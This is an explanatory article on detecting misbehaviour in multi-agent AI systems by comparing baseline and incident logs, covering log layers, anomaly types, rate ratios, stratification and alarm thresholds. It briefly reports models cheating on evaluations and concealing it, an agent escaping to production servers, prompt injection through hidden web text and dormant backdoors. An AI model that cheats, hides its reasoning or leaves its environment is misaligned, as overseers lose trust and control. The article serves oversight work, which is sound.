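# Comparing baseline and incident behaviour in the logs of multi-agent AI systems

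## What agent logs record and what a baseline is

Investigators who suspect that a group of AI agents has misbehaved can compare the group's logs from the suspect period with its logs from a period they take as normal. Security teams have monitored computer users in a similar way since the 1980s. The comparison is harder with agents because they leave several kinds of record, all partial, and their normal behaviour changes with every task.

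An agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. The tools might be a web browser, a database or a command line. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) split the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool and observes the outcome, then starts again. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text.

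A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share tasks, tools or infrastructure, whether or not anyone meant them to interact. According to the law firm Reed Smith, joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of five countries describes a planned system as one in which each agent has its own model, tools, permissions and memory. An unplanned system may just be a few hundred agents that do unrelated jobs but write to the same storage. In both kinds, failures can emerge from the interactions between agents, as Reid and colleagues point out.

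Investigators had reason to read such logs several times in the summer of 2026. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists disclosures by OpenAI on July 21, by Anthropic on July 30 and by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, on August 4. In OpenAI's case, an agent moved from a closed research environment to the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

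### The layers of record

The fullest record of a single agent is its transcript, which lists the messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and results of one run in order. *BekchiAI* (2026), for example, describes a monitoring platform that stores an event for the start of a session and one for each call to the model, with the model's name, the amount of text in and out, and the delay. It also stores events for each tool call and its result, each web address the agent visits, the plan it states, any action that a policy blocks, and the outcome.

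Innocent-looking reasoning in a transcript is weak evidence that a model behaved well. AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated, meaning that they broke a task's rules or went outside its bounds to reach the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models wrote almost no reasoning for the step where they cheated. When AISI asked them afterwards, models said what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

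A tool-call trace keeps only the calls, their arguments, their results and their times. It is easier to count than prose, but it doesn't show what a tool did beyond the result it returned. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that runs a script. The trace records a successful call, and the operating system's log records a process that writes to a file. An analyst needs both to tell whether the script did the job the agent was given, because the trace doesn't show the script's effect and the system log doesn't show its purpose.

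To solve this, they recorded both streams from outside the agent's code and then joined them. The tool links an action to a model's response if the action follows within a fraction of a second, if the same file or command appears in both, or if the action comes from a process that the agent started. This slowed the agents by about 3% on average. In one test, hidden text on a web page misdirected a coding agent. The tool merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model read the result and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal.

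Messages between agents form another layer, which developers record less consistently. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model that drives most agents.) The review found that logging tools cover the run as a whole and individual calls to models and tools well, but often miss exchanges between agents. To reconstruct those exchanges, a log must record who handed what to whom as well as what each agent did. Records of permissions are patchy too, so a log may show an action but not whether the agent was allowed to take it.

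These gaps can hide problems. One benchmark in the survey, AgentLeak, found that private information can travel through internal messages without ever appearing in the system's final output. Zheng and colleagues watched a team of six coding agents and collected 3,153 events after merging. The events showed agents blocking one another over locked files and repeatedly retrying. Monitoring inside each agent's application could not capture this team-level pattern.

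Infrastructure logs come from the machines and services around the agents. Network logs record which machine contacted which address, identity logs record which account signed in and what it was permitted to do, and storage logs record which files were read, changed or deleted. They are especially useful because they do not depend on the agent's own software. Scientific American reported that general monitoring of network traffic raised the alarm in the incident that AISI disclosed in August 2026. Infrastructure logs may also be the only record of agents that nobody registered. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems.

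Infrastructure logs record activity but not what it means. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a connection to a model service proves that a program communicates with a model, but not that the program acts on anything. A chat window and an agent look the same on the network. The paper proposes looking for the connection together with activity on the machine, such as command lines or automated browsers that the program has started. Identity logs are also limited, because if twenty agents share one account, the entries don't show which one acted.

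Ordinary logs also leave out the model's internal activations. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists these as a separate surface for oversight, alongside visible reasoning, external actions and communication between agents.

Wang and colleagues stress that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that the system never captured, and that a bigger log is not necessarily a more adequate one. They also warn that two logging systems can put the same label on events that mean different things. If an operator changes its logging software between the normal period and the suspect one, some of the difference between the logs may come from the labels rather than the agents' behaviour.

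### Baselines, windows and thresholds

A baseline is a record of behaviour that an analyst treats as normal and compares other behaviour against. The incident window is the period and set of agents in which someone suspects something went wrong. Suppose fifty coding agents together delete about 40 files an hour in an ordinary week, and 400 an hour on one Tuesday afternoon. The logs of the ordinary week are the baseline, and Tuesday afternoon is the incident window for those fifty agents.

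The survey *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) defines anomalies as patterns in data that do not conform to a well-defined notion of normal behaviour. Many methods give each record a score for how far it departs from normal. The analyst then reads the highest-scoring records or sets a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. With a threshold of 100 deletions an hour, the Tuesday would trigger an alarm, but so would any large clean-up job.

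The definition's "well-defined" requirement is hard to meet. Chandola and colleagues note that normal behaviour has blurred boundaries and keeps changing, and that people who act maliciously adapt to look normal. Labelled examples of misconduct are also scarce, so a common approach models only the normal records and flags whatever does not fit. If the baseline already contains misconduct, the comparison treats that misconduct as normal. Even a clean baseline has limits. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes harmful behaviour built into a model's weights that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears, and until then there is nothing unusual to log.

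Agent behaviour can be checked against something other than past behaviour. Some of the detectors that Wang and colleagues review learn what is normal from earlier runs, while others look for a fixed pattern in the current run, such as the same calls repeating without progress. *BekchiAI* compares the tools an agent listed in its plan with the tools it called, and reports any that were unplanned or missing. This comparison needs no earlier runs, but the agent has to state a plan worth checking.

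### Three kinds of anomaly

Chandola and colleagues sort anomalies into three categories, which are still the standard ones.

A point anomaly is a single record that is unusual compared with all the others. One example is a credit card payment far larger than the owner's usual spending. In agent logs, it might be a single request to the payroll database from an agent that had previously read only product manuals.

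A contextual anomaly is behaviour that is unusual only in a particular context. A weekly shopping bill of $1,000 is normal for some people at Christmas but strange in July. Similarly, deleting 300 files is normal for an agent doing a clean-up task but not for one summarising a report. Detecting this kind of anomaly requires a log that records the context, in this case the task, as well as the behaviour.

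A collective anomaly is a group of records that is unusual as a combination, though each record may be ordinary. In a heart tracing, for example, a low value is normal, but one that lasts too long is a sign of an irregular beat. Similarly, thirty agents might each read a different page of a thirty-page confidential file, all within their permissions. Together they would have read the whole file, though no single log entry would look unusual.

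Collective anomalies matter most for groups of agents, because a group can do things that none of its members does alone. Wang and colleagues point out that a problem may arise in a handoff or a chain of messages, while the detector labels a single agent or step. Small departures can also add up. One agent that retries a failed request three times a minute does little harm, but 500 agents doing so together send 1,500 requests a minute to a server that may already be struggling. An analyst who scores each agent separately will see 500 small departures and miss the incident.

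Collective anomalies are also the hardest to find. They exist only among related records, so an analyst has to know which records belong together, and many logs omit the links between agents. In 2009 most research dealt with point anomalies, and Chandola and colleagues left techniques for collective anomalies out of their survey because those techniques differ so much from the others. Newer detectors for agents are designed to find collective anomalies. MAStitch, described by Wang and colleagues, first evaluates each agent's part of the record and then combines the results with the context of the whole system.

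### From computer users to agents

Behavioural baselines come from computer security. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection, begins its timeline in 1980, when James P. Anderson proposed in a technical report that audit records could reveal misuse of computers. In 1985 the US Navy funded the research institute SRI to build IDES, a prototype that combined statistics with fixed rules. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* followed in 1986 and set out how a system could analyse behaviour. A profile of normal activity was attractive because it might expose a new attack, which a list of known attacks would miss.

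*NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, describes an early system at Los Alamos National Laboratory that summarised activity in weekly profiles, one for each user and one for the network as a whole, and checked these against rules written by experts. Commercial products later adopted the idea under the name user behaviour analytics. In 2015 the research firm Gartner coined the term "user and entity behaviour analytics" to cover profiles of devices, applications and servers as well as people.

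Agents lack several of the regularities that these products relied on, although they seem to fit the word "entity" well enough. They follow set objectives, and *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that this makes them more predictable than people in some respects.

Most people's computer use follows a daily cycle, so a login at three in the morning is worth investigating. Agents start whenever a task arrives, at any hour. An agent may also make dozens of calls within a few seconds and then none for an hour, and a weekly profile in the style of Los Alamos would average out that burst. An agent's logs depend more on its task than on the time. If the same agent reads contracts on Monday and rewrites software on Tuesday, the two days' logs will have little in common even though nothing is wrong.

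Security analysts often compare an employee's behaviour with that of colleagues in similar jobs, on the assumption that the colleagues will not all start behaving abnormally at once. Analysts cannot rely on this assumption when agents run on the same model, because a flaw in the model or a change in their shared instructions can change how they all behave at once. If that happens, each agent will still look normal compared with its peers.

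Developers also replace the models, often several times a year. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, wrote agents' runs as sequences of four letters, for exploring, executing, planning and verifying. The study found that models have recognisable profiles and that larger models verify their work more often. If this holds generally, a model update can make a baseline obsolete at once. Normal behaviour can also change gradually as tasks and users change, which analysts call drift.

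Baselines need to persist from one session to the next. As of April 2026, agent deployment frameworks did not support persistent baselines, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Operators also report that normal agent behaviour is hard to define.

### Three questions for one comparison

A difference between an incident window and the baseline shows that behaviour changed, but not whether the change was harmful or what caused it.

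In the made-up case of the fifty coding agents, deletions rose from 40 an hour to 400. If the logs from both periods are complete and use the same labels, the increase establishes that the agents' behaviour changed. It doesn't establish harm, because the files may have been temporary ones that their owner wanted deleted. To judge harm, an investigator needs a standard from outside the comparison, such as the agents' permissions, their instructions, or the owner's account of what the files were for. The choice of standard can change the verdict because, as Wang and colleagues observe, the same run can meet one set of criteria and violate another. Harm can also occur without a detectable change. Deleting one irreplaceable file barely changes the hourly count, and agents that have misbehaved since their first day show no difference from their baseline.

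The cause of the difference is even harder to establish. The agents may have received a clean-up task that afternoon, or the operator may have updated the model at noon. An outage may also have left behind thousands of half-written files that the agents were removing. This would be reactive activity, a change in what agents do in response to an outside event. Each of these events is a possible confound, a third factor that differs between baseline and incident and could by itself produce the difference.

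Wang and colleagues distinguish anomaly detection, which determines whether abnormal behaviour is present, from diagnosis, which starts from a known failure and looks for the agent or step responsible. Most diagnostic methods in their survey infer responsibility from recorded runs, which does not establish that changing the suspected step would have changed the result. Among the few that go further, DoVer edits the suspected message, instruction or plan and reruns the rest of the work to see whether the outcome differs. This gives much better evidence of cause, but it requires a setting that investigators can restore and replay. Where agents have taken irreversible actions or relied on outside services, a faithful rerun may be impossible, and the cause remains an inference from the logs.

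## How a comparison between a baseline and an incident is designed

Investigators who cannot rerun the agents have to rely on how they set up the comparison between the baseline and incident logs. They choose which events to count, what to divide the counts by, whose behaviour to treat as normal, and which periods to compare. In the example below, these choices determine whether the comparison shows a 16-fold rise or no rise.

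### What to count, and per what

Suppose an operator runs 100 agents around the clock for an ordinary week, a total of 16,800 agent-hours. The logs for that week contain 840 denied-access events, in which an agent asks for a file or service and the system refuses. Later, someone complains about what the agents did on one day. On that day, 400 agents worked 9,600 agent-hours, and the logs contain 1,920 denied-access events.

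Denials are easy to count because the permission system logs them. A denial is not necessarily misconduct, since an agent may have received a task that it had no permission to finish. Retries can also inflate the count, because one agent that asks for the same file 60 times adds 60 events. Counting agents with at least one denial avoids this, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that tried once from one that tried all day. *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis* (Rose, Geist and Bruschettini, 2025) makes the same point about medical trials, where a yes-or-no outcome doesn't show how often something happened to each patient.

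Event counts can't be analysed without knowing the exposure, the total time (or space) over which the events could have occurred. Denials rose 16-fold, from an average of 120 a day in the ordinary week to 1,920 on the day of the incident. But four times as many agents were running that day, so the rate per agent-hour rose only 4-fold, from 0.05 (840 divided by 16,800) to 0.20 (1,920 divided by 9,600). The count matters to the owner of a server that had to refuse all those requests, while someone who wants to know whether the agents behaved differently needs the rate.

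Agent-hours are not always the best unit. If a model update makes agents work twice as fast, they will make twice as many requests of every kind per hour, so denials per agent-hour will double even though denials per tool call stay the same. But the agents' behaviour also changes the number of tool calls. An agent with 10 denials in 100 calls has a rate of 10%. If it also gets stuck in a loop and makes 400 harmless status checks, its rate falls to 2%, although it still has 10 denials. Denials per task are easy to interpret when tasks are about the same size, but the analyst needs a rule for tasks that were still running when the window closed. It's probably best to calculate the rate in two units and, if the results differ, to find out why.

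### Splitting the hours by task

The rate per agent-hour counts every hour the same. Suppose the operator's task records distinguish easy tasks, where agents have all the permissions they need, from blocked tasks, where they can't access something they need. The analyst can then split both the hours and the denials by type of task.

| Task type | Baseline hours | Baseline denials | Baseline rate | Incident hours | Incident denials | Incident rate |
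|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15,120 | 302 | 0.02 | 3,840 | 77 | 0.02 |
| Blocked | 1,680 | 538 | 0.32 | 5,760 | 1,843 | 0.32 |
| All | 16,800 | 840 | 0.05 | 9,600 | 1,920 | 0.20 |

The rate did not change within each kind of task, but blocked tasks grew from 10% of the hours to 60%. The overall rate is an average weighted by hours, so it rose from 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05 to 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.20. The change in task mix therefore explains the whole 4-fold rise in the rate. The extra agents multiplied the daily count by another factor of four, which accounts for the full 16-fold rise in the count without any change in how the agents behaved.

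Statisticians call this kind of split stratification. *Methods for stratification of person-time and events* describes it for studies of disease, where researchers divide both the cases and the time at risk into groups before calculating rates. Dividing the time matters as much as dividing the events. An analyst who split only the denials would find that denials on blocked tasks rose from 77 a day to 1,843, a 24-fold increase that looks worse than the original rise.

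Stratification can also reveal a change that the overall rate doesn't show. If the rates on both kinds of task doubled while blocked tasks fell from 10% of hours to about 1.7%, the overall rate would stay at 0.05.

The split can be misleading if the labels don't come from the task assignments or if the operator didn't set the mix of tasks. If an analyst labels a task "blocked" because it produced many denials, the rate on blocked tasks will be high in every period by construction, and a real change in behaviour will look like a change in the mix. If the agents picked their own tasks and kept picking ones that led to closed files, the shift from 10% to 60% is itself the change in behaviour, and stratifying would hide it.

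### Choosing the reference

So far the example has compared the agents with their own past. Security products often do this for people. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), for example, keeps a moving average of each user's logins and downloads and scores departures from it. For agents, *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) took the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline and compared later behaviour with it in rolling windows of 50 interactions. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, but the workflows were simulated, so this is weak evidence of how fast real agents drift. Agents may also still be learning the task during their first 20 interactions, in which case this design would count ordinary progress as drift.

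Comparing an agent with its own past can reveal a change, but not misconduct that was there from the start. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes automated programs that run quietly and steadily for so long that a detector learns to treat them as normal, even though no human user could plausibly behave that way. *Unsupervised User-Based Insider Threat Detection Using Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) warns that it is hard to guarantee that historical audit data is free of threats. In the worked example, the agents may have been probing closed files all along, in which case the 0.32 on blocked tasks was never acceptable.

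An investigator can also compare the suspect agents with their peers over the same period. An outage or a sudden batch of new tasks affects both groups, so it explains little of any difference between them. This works only if the peers are comparable. In *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*, Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2022) grouped computer users by how they signed in, then looked for users who departed from their group. They describe accurate grouping as the statistical challenge. Agents with the same kind of task and the same permissions form the natural group. But copies of one model can all change at once, and suspect agents that share storage or messages with their peers may have changed the peers' behaviour. Agents that run on a different model, with separate storage, make a better comparison group when the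 operator has them.

The third possible reference is a written specification of what the agents may do. AudAgent, a system in the survey by Wang and colleagues, turns a privacy policy written in ordinary language into formal rules and checks what agents do with data against them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each agent a "contract" with hard and soft rules. Breaking a hard rule once breaches the contract, but an agent may break a soft rule if it recovers within a set number of steps. Checking against a specification can reveal a violation on an agent's first day, because it requires no history or peers for comparison. It won't reveal harm that nobody foresaw when writing the specification, or show whether 1,920 denials in a day is a lot.

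Some systems combine references into a single score. The contract framework's drift score gives 60% of the weight to rule-breaking and 40% to how far an agent's recent mix of actions differs from that in a session known to comply. A single score is useful for a dashboard, but an investigator should keep the parts separate, because combining them hides which reference an agent differs from. For example, agents that differ from their own past but not from their peers probably share a cause, such as an outage or a new instruction.

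### Windows, and the gap between them

Disease surveillance provides more evidence about how to choose windows than work on agents does. Health agencies face much the same problem when they compare each day's clinic visits with recent days to spot outbreaks. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, added artificial cases to real daily counts from 308 US military facilities and 340 hospital emergency departments, then measured how often different methods detected them. They set every method to flag 1% of days, so that none could do better just by raising more alerts.

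The standard method used a baseline of seven recent days and detected the extra cases in the military data 40.6% of the time. The researchers then adjusted for the total number of visits, prevented implausibly small estimates of normal variation, lengthened the baseline to 28 days, and compared weekdays only with weekdays. Together, these four changes raised detection to 82.0%.

The same changes did not work best everywhere. The military clinics were nearly empty at weekends, but the emergency departments were about equally busy every day. In the emergency department data, separating weekdays from weekends lowered detection slightly, from 64.8% to 62.1%, because the method had to use older data to fill its baseline. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* reports that when New York City tested the changes on its own data, the longer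 baseline and the weekday split made little difference, and the city kept only the other two changes.

The right baseline length depends on how activity in the logs repeats. Agent activity may follow task batches more than the calendar, so a baseline should cover several complete batches. A longer baseline gives a steadier average, but it also takes in more changes to the system. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) notes that software updates and configuration changes keep altering the logs. If the operator replaced the model or the logging software ten days before the incident, a nine-day baseline from between the change and the incident is probably better than a month that mixes two systems.

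The length of the incident window also affects the measured change. If denials rise tenfold for two hours and the analyst averages over the whole day, the measured rise is only 1.75-fold. If the analyst searches for the two hours with the most denials, the result will exaggerate the rise, for reasons explained below. It is better to set the start and end using something other than the measure under study, such as the time of a complaint or the launch and shutdown of the suspect agents.

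Analysts should usually leave a gap between the baseline window and the incident window. Tokars and colleagues followed standard practice by leaving out the two days just before the day under test, so that the early rise of an outbreak would not raise the baseline. Agents may also show early signs of a problem, such as a growing number of failed requests, in the days before anyone notices it. If the denial rate had tripled in the last two days of the baseline week, the baseline rate would be about 0.079 instead of 0.05, and the rise on the incident day would look like 2.5-fold instead of 4-fold.

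Nobody knows in advance how long the gap between the baseline and the incident should be. Investigators can try several lengths and report all the results. They should still read the logs from the gap, because the incident may have begun then. If the misconduct has gone on for months, a gap of a few days will not keep it out of the baseline.

### How uncertain a rate ratio is

A rate ratio is one rate divided by another, here 0.20 divided by 0.05, or 4. Even if nothing changes, two periods rarely have the same rate, so the analyst needs to know how far the ratio could be from 1 by chance.

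The simplest approach assumes that denials occur independently and at a constant average rate. Daily counts then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. With a mean of 120 denials a day, the standard deviation is the square root of 120, or about 11, so about 95% of days would have between 98 and 142 denials.

Under this assumption, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of events in the two windows. In the worked example, this is √(1/840 + 1/1,920), or about 0.041. Multiplying it by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of 1.08. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 4 ÷ 1.08 to 4 × 1.08, or about 3.7 to 4.3. If the assumptions hold, an interval calculated this way should contain the true ratio 95% of the time.

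The formula uses the number of events, not the number of agents, so a large fleet with few denials still gives an imprecise ratio. If either window has no events, the interval is undefined, as *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* points out. This will happen often with serious misconduct, because a good baseline should not contain any.

The Poisson assumption rarely holds for agents. One denial tends to cause another, because the agent retries or looks for a different route to the same file. Some agents have harder tasks than others. An expired password can produce hundreds of denials across the fleet in a minute. These effects make counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, which statisticians call overdispersion.

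Ignoring overdispersion makes an analyst overconfident. Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, simulated epidemics with a known rate of spread and checked how often 90% intervals contained it. The Poisson intervals contained the true value 82% of the time when the variance was 1.5 times the mean, but only half the time when it was six times the mean. The simplest remedy is to estimate the ratio of the variance to the mean from the data and multiply the standard error by its square root. An alternative is the negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean. In their simulations, both remedies brought the intervals close to the stated 90%.

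### Why copies launched together are not independent

Operators often launch agents in batches. Agents in a batch start with the same model, the same instructions and similar tasks, and they may share an account or a server. If one of them cannot open a folder, the others probably can't either. Forty such agents therefore provide much less information than forty unrelated agents.

The standard correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the batch size and r is the correlation between agents in the same batch. When r = 0, agents in the same batch are no more alike than agents from different batches, and when r = 1, they all do the same thing. For 400 agents in batches of 40 with r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, so the 400 agents provide as much information as about 400 / 8.8 ≈ 45 independent ones. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster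 randomized trials*, the formula applies to counts as well as averages, provided the groups are all the same size.

Adding agents to the existing batches hardly raises the effective number. With ten batches and r = 0.2, it stays below 50 however many copies the operator launches. Splitting the same 400 agents into 40 batches of ten would raise it to about 143.

In experiments, copies of a model tended to fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave missions to pairs of agents that ran on the same model, with the second agent continuing the first one's work. The two agents failed 39.4% and 37.2% of the missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Some of this association could come from the handoff, since a bad start makes the second agent's job harder. When the researchers replaced one copy with a different model,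 the association weakened.

Much of the association between copies' errors seems to come from the tasks. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of a model played a card game that required them to work out what their teammates knew. The difficulty of each case and the model's accuracy were enough to predict joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.906, which made 30 copies equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Within a single question, however, the copies' errors were essentially uncorrelated.

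That is encouraging for log analysis, because it suggests that stratifying by task removes much of the correlation as well as the confound. Some correlation will remain. Some of Fortuna and Bertalanič's runs used different versions of the instructions, and until they accounted for this, the errors of teammates on the same question had a correlation of up to 0.65 in one model. Instructions also differ between batches of working agents, and these agents can influence each other through messages and shared files, whereas these figures come from answers the copies gave before any communication.

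The analyst therefore has to estimate r from the operator's own logs, by comparing how much batches differ from one another with how much agents differ within a batch. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives typical values of 0.01 to 0.10 for groups of students. At r = 0.05, the 400 agents would provide as much information as 136 independent agents. At r = 0.9, they would provide only as much as 11, and the analyst may as well treat each batch as a single observation.

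Suppose the variance in both windows of the worked example is 8.8 times what the Poisson model assumes. The standard error is then about three times as large (the square root of 8.8), and the interval for the 4-fold rise widens from 3.7–4.3 to about 3.1–5.1. This increase in the standard error is in line with *evalci* (2026), a paper on a tool for comparing language models, which cites earlier work as finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones.

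Even this wider interval is far from 1, because the rise in the example is real. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it cannot show that the rise had a cause other than a change in the agents' behaviour. The correction matters more for the finding that nothing changed within each kind of task. On blocked tasks the ratio is 1.0, with an interval of about 0.75 to 1.33. On easy tasks, which produced only 77 denials on the incident day, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.1, so the analyst cannot rule out a doubling of the denial rate.

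### Windows chosen because they looked extreme

All these calculations assume that the analyst did not choose the incident window because of its high count. In practice, people often start investigating at the tallest spike on a chart.

Comparing an extreme day with the days after it can be misleading because of regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students who do extremely well on a midterm. They do worse on the final exam on average, even though they are no less able, because part of an extreme score is usually luck. The tallest spike in a chart is also partly luck. Suppose nothing changes for 30 days, and daily denials average 120 with a variance 8.8 times the mean. The busiest day will have about 186 denials, or 55% more than average. If the operator rewrites the agents' instructions that evening, the count will probably fall the next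 day even if the new instructions have no effect, so they will seem to have worked.

An analyst who searches through many measures is also more likely to get a false alarm. If 20 unrelated measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

An outside complaint is a much better reason to choose a window than a spike in the measure being compared, because the complaint does not depend on that measure. If a spike is the only reason available, the analyst should compare it with similar extremes. For example, the busiest day of this month should be compared with the busiest days of earlier months rather than with an average day. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends looking at periods in which nobody intervened, or at a control group, to see how much of a change would have happened anyway.

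### Placebo windows and fixing the measure

A placebo window is a period with no known incident that the analyst treats as if one had happened. The analyst runs the same comparison on it, with the same unit, baseline length and gap. Repeating this for many periods shows how large a ratio arises when nothing is wrong. Economists use this method to study the effects of laws, and *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) calls it an in-time placebo test. The method needs no Poisson assumption and no estimate of r, because the placebo results reflect any overdispersion and correlation in the real data.

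The number of placebos limits the strength of the evidence. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) used 13 placebos, some from earlier dates and some from other places. If the regulation had no effect, its result would still be more extreme than all 13 about one time in 14, or 7%. An analyst needs at least 19 placebos to reach the conventional 5%. The placebo windows should overlap as little as possible, because two windows that share most of their days are nearly the same test.

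Placebo windows also have to resemble the incident window in everything except the incident. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (2026) looked at whether people search the web more after a chatbot answers them. The researchers compared users with others whose activity over 30 days was similar. In that comparison, inserted timestamps at which nothing had happened reproduced about 75% of the apparent increase. Most of the increase disappeared when the researchers instead compared with moments of similar recent activity.

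In the worked example, quiet days with 100 agents and few blocked tasks would make poor placebos, because the 4-fold rise would stand out against them. An earlier day without an incident, on which blocked tasks also took up 60% of the hours, would be far more useful. It would show the same 4-fold rise, which would expose the confound even if nobody had thought to split the data by task. However, a reassuring placebo result does not prove that the comparison is sound. The same researchers simulated a case with no true effect in which their matching method still reported one, and a realistic placebo check could not distinguish it from a case in which the method worked.

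A related check uses a comparison that the suspected cause could not have affected. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, call this a negative control and add that it must be open to the same biases as the main comparison. Bhardwaj and colleagues included one in their experiment on teams of three agents by replacing the model behind only one agent. If the task mix or the servers had changed between conditions, the results for the unchanged pair should have changed too. None of the 15 comparisons for that pair showed a significant difference.

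None of these checks works if the analyst keeps adjusting the comparison until the result is interesting. The contract experiment shows how easily that could happen. When two agents ran on different models from the same company, both failed on 74% of the missions that at least one of them failed. With models from different companies, the figure was 79%. The difference arose because one of the models was much weaker and often failed alone, but an analyst looking for an interesting result could take it as evidence that using a second company makes joint failures more common. A measure that is not sensitive to how often each agent fails showed no significant difference.

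Investigators should write down the measure, the unit, the reference, the windows and the gap before opening the incident logs. Bots and colleagues recommend also deciding in advance what will count as a null result. An investigator who has already seen the logs can still choose the measure using some of the batches and test it on the rest. The split should keep each batch whole, because its two halves share the same instructions and tasks, so the second would mostly repeat the first.

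## Why fixed alarm thresholds fail

An investigator can tailor a comparison to one incident, but an operator who monitors agents around the clock needs an automatic rule. The most common rule raises an alarm when a measure is more than three standard deviations above its average, with both calculated from the baseline. If an agent deletes an average of 10 files an hour, with a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is 10 + 3 × 2 = 16 deletions an hour.

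This three-sigma rule (sigma is the symbol for standard deviation) comes from the control charts that Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced in factories in the 1920s. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt note in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that if a measure follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, 0.27% of its values lie more than three standard deviations from the average. Half of these are on the high side, so the agent above would set off a false alarm in 0.135% of hours, or about once a month. That would be acceptable for one agent and one measure with a clean, stable baseline, but operators of large groups track many agents and many measures without such a baseline.

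### When misconduct is rare

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of a million sessions. A detector catches 99% of the bad sessions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. It will produce 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is only about 1%.

Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, the share of sessions that are bad (here 1 in 10,000). Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this argument to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The anomaly detectors with published test results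 at the time had false alarm rates far above 1 in 100,000.

In the million sessions, perfect detection would add one real alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms and raise precision to 9%. Operators can get fewer false alarms by raising the threshold, but they will then miss more bad sessions.

Even with a precision of 1%, an alarm is informative, because it raises the probability of misconduct 100-fold. A second check with the same error rates would reduce the 10,098 alarms to about 98 real and 100 false ones, but only if the two checks err independently. Two reviewers that run on the same AI model probably won't, because copies of a model often fail together.

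The base rate of bad sessions is much higher in an investigation than in routine monitoring. Suppose a complaint narrows the search to 1,000 sessions, 100 of which are bad. A detector that catches 99% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will produce 99 real alarms and 9 false ones, a precision of 92%. A detector that is nearly useless for routine monitoring may work well on an incident window.

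### Thousands of tests a day

An operator who checks 20 measures for each of 500 agents every hour runs 240,000 tests a day. With a 0.135% chance of a false alarm on each test, that produces an average of 324 false alarms a day, even if every measure is normally distributed and no agent misbehaves.

*Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) describes this problem in a test of 2,492 detectors on simulated network traffic. The detectors produced about 1.57 million scores in under six hours. At a cut-off of 0.3%, which analysts often borrow from the three-sigma rule, the detectors raised about 14 alerts a minute.

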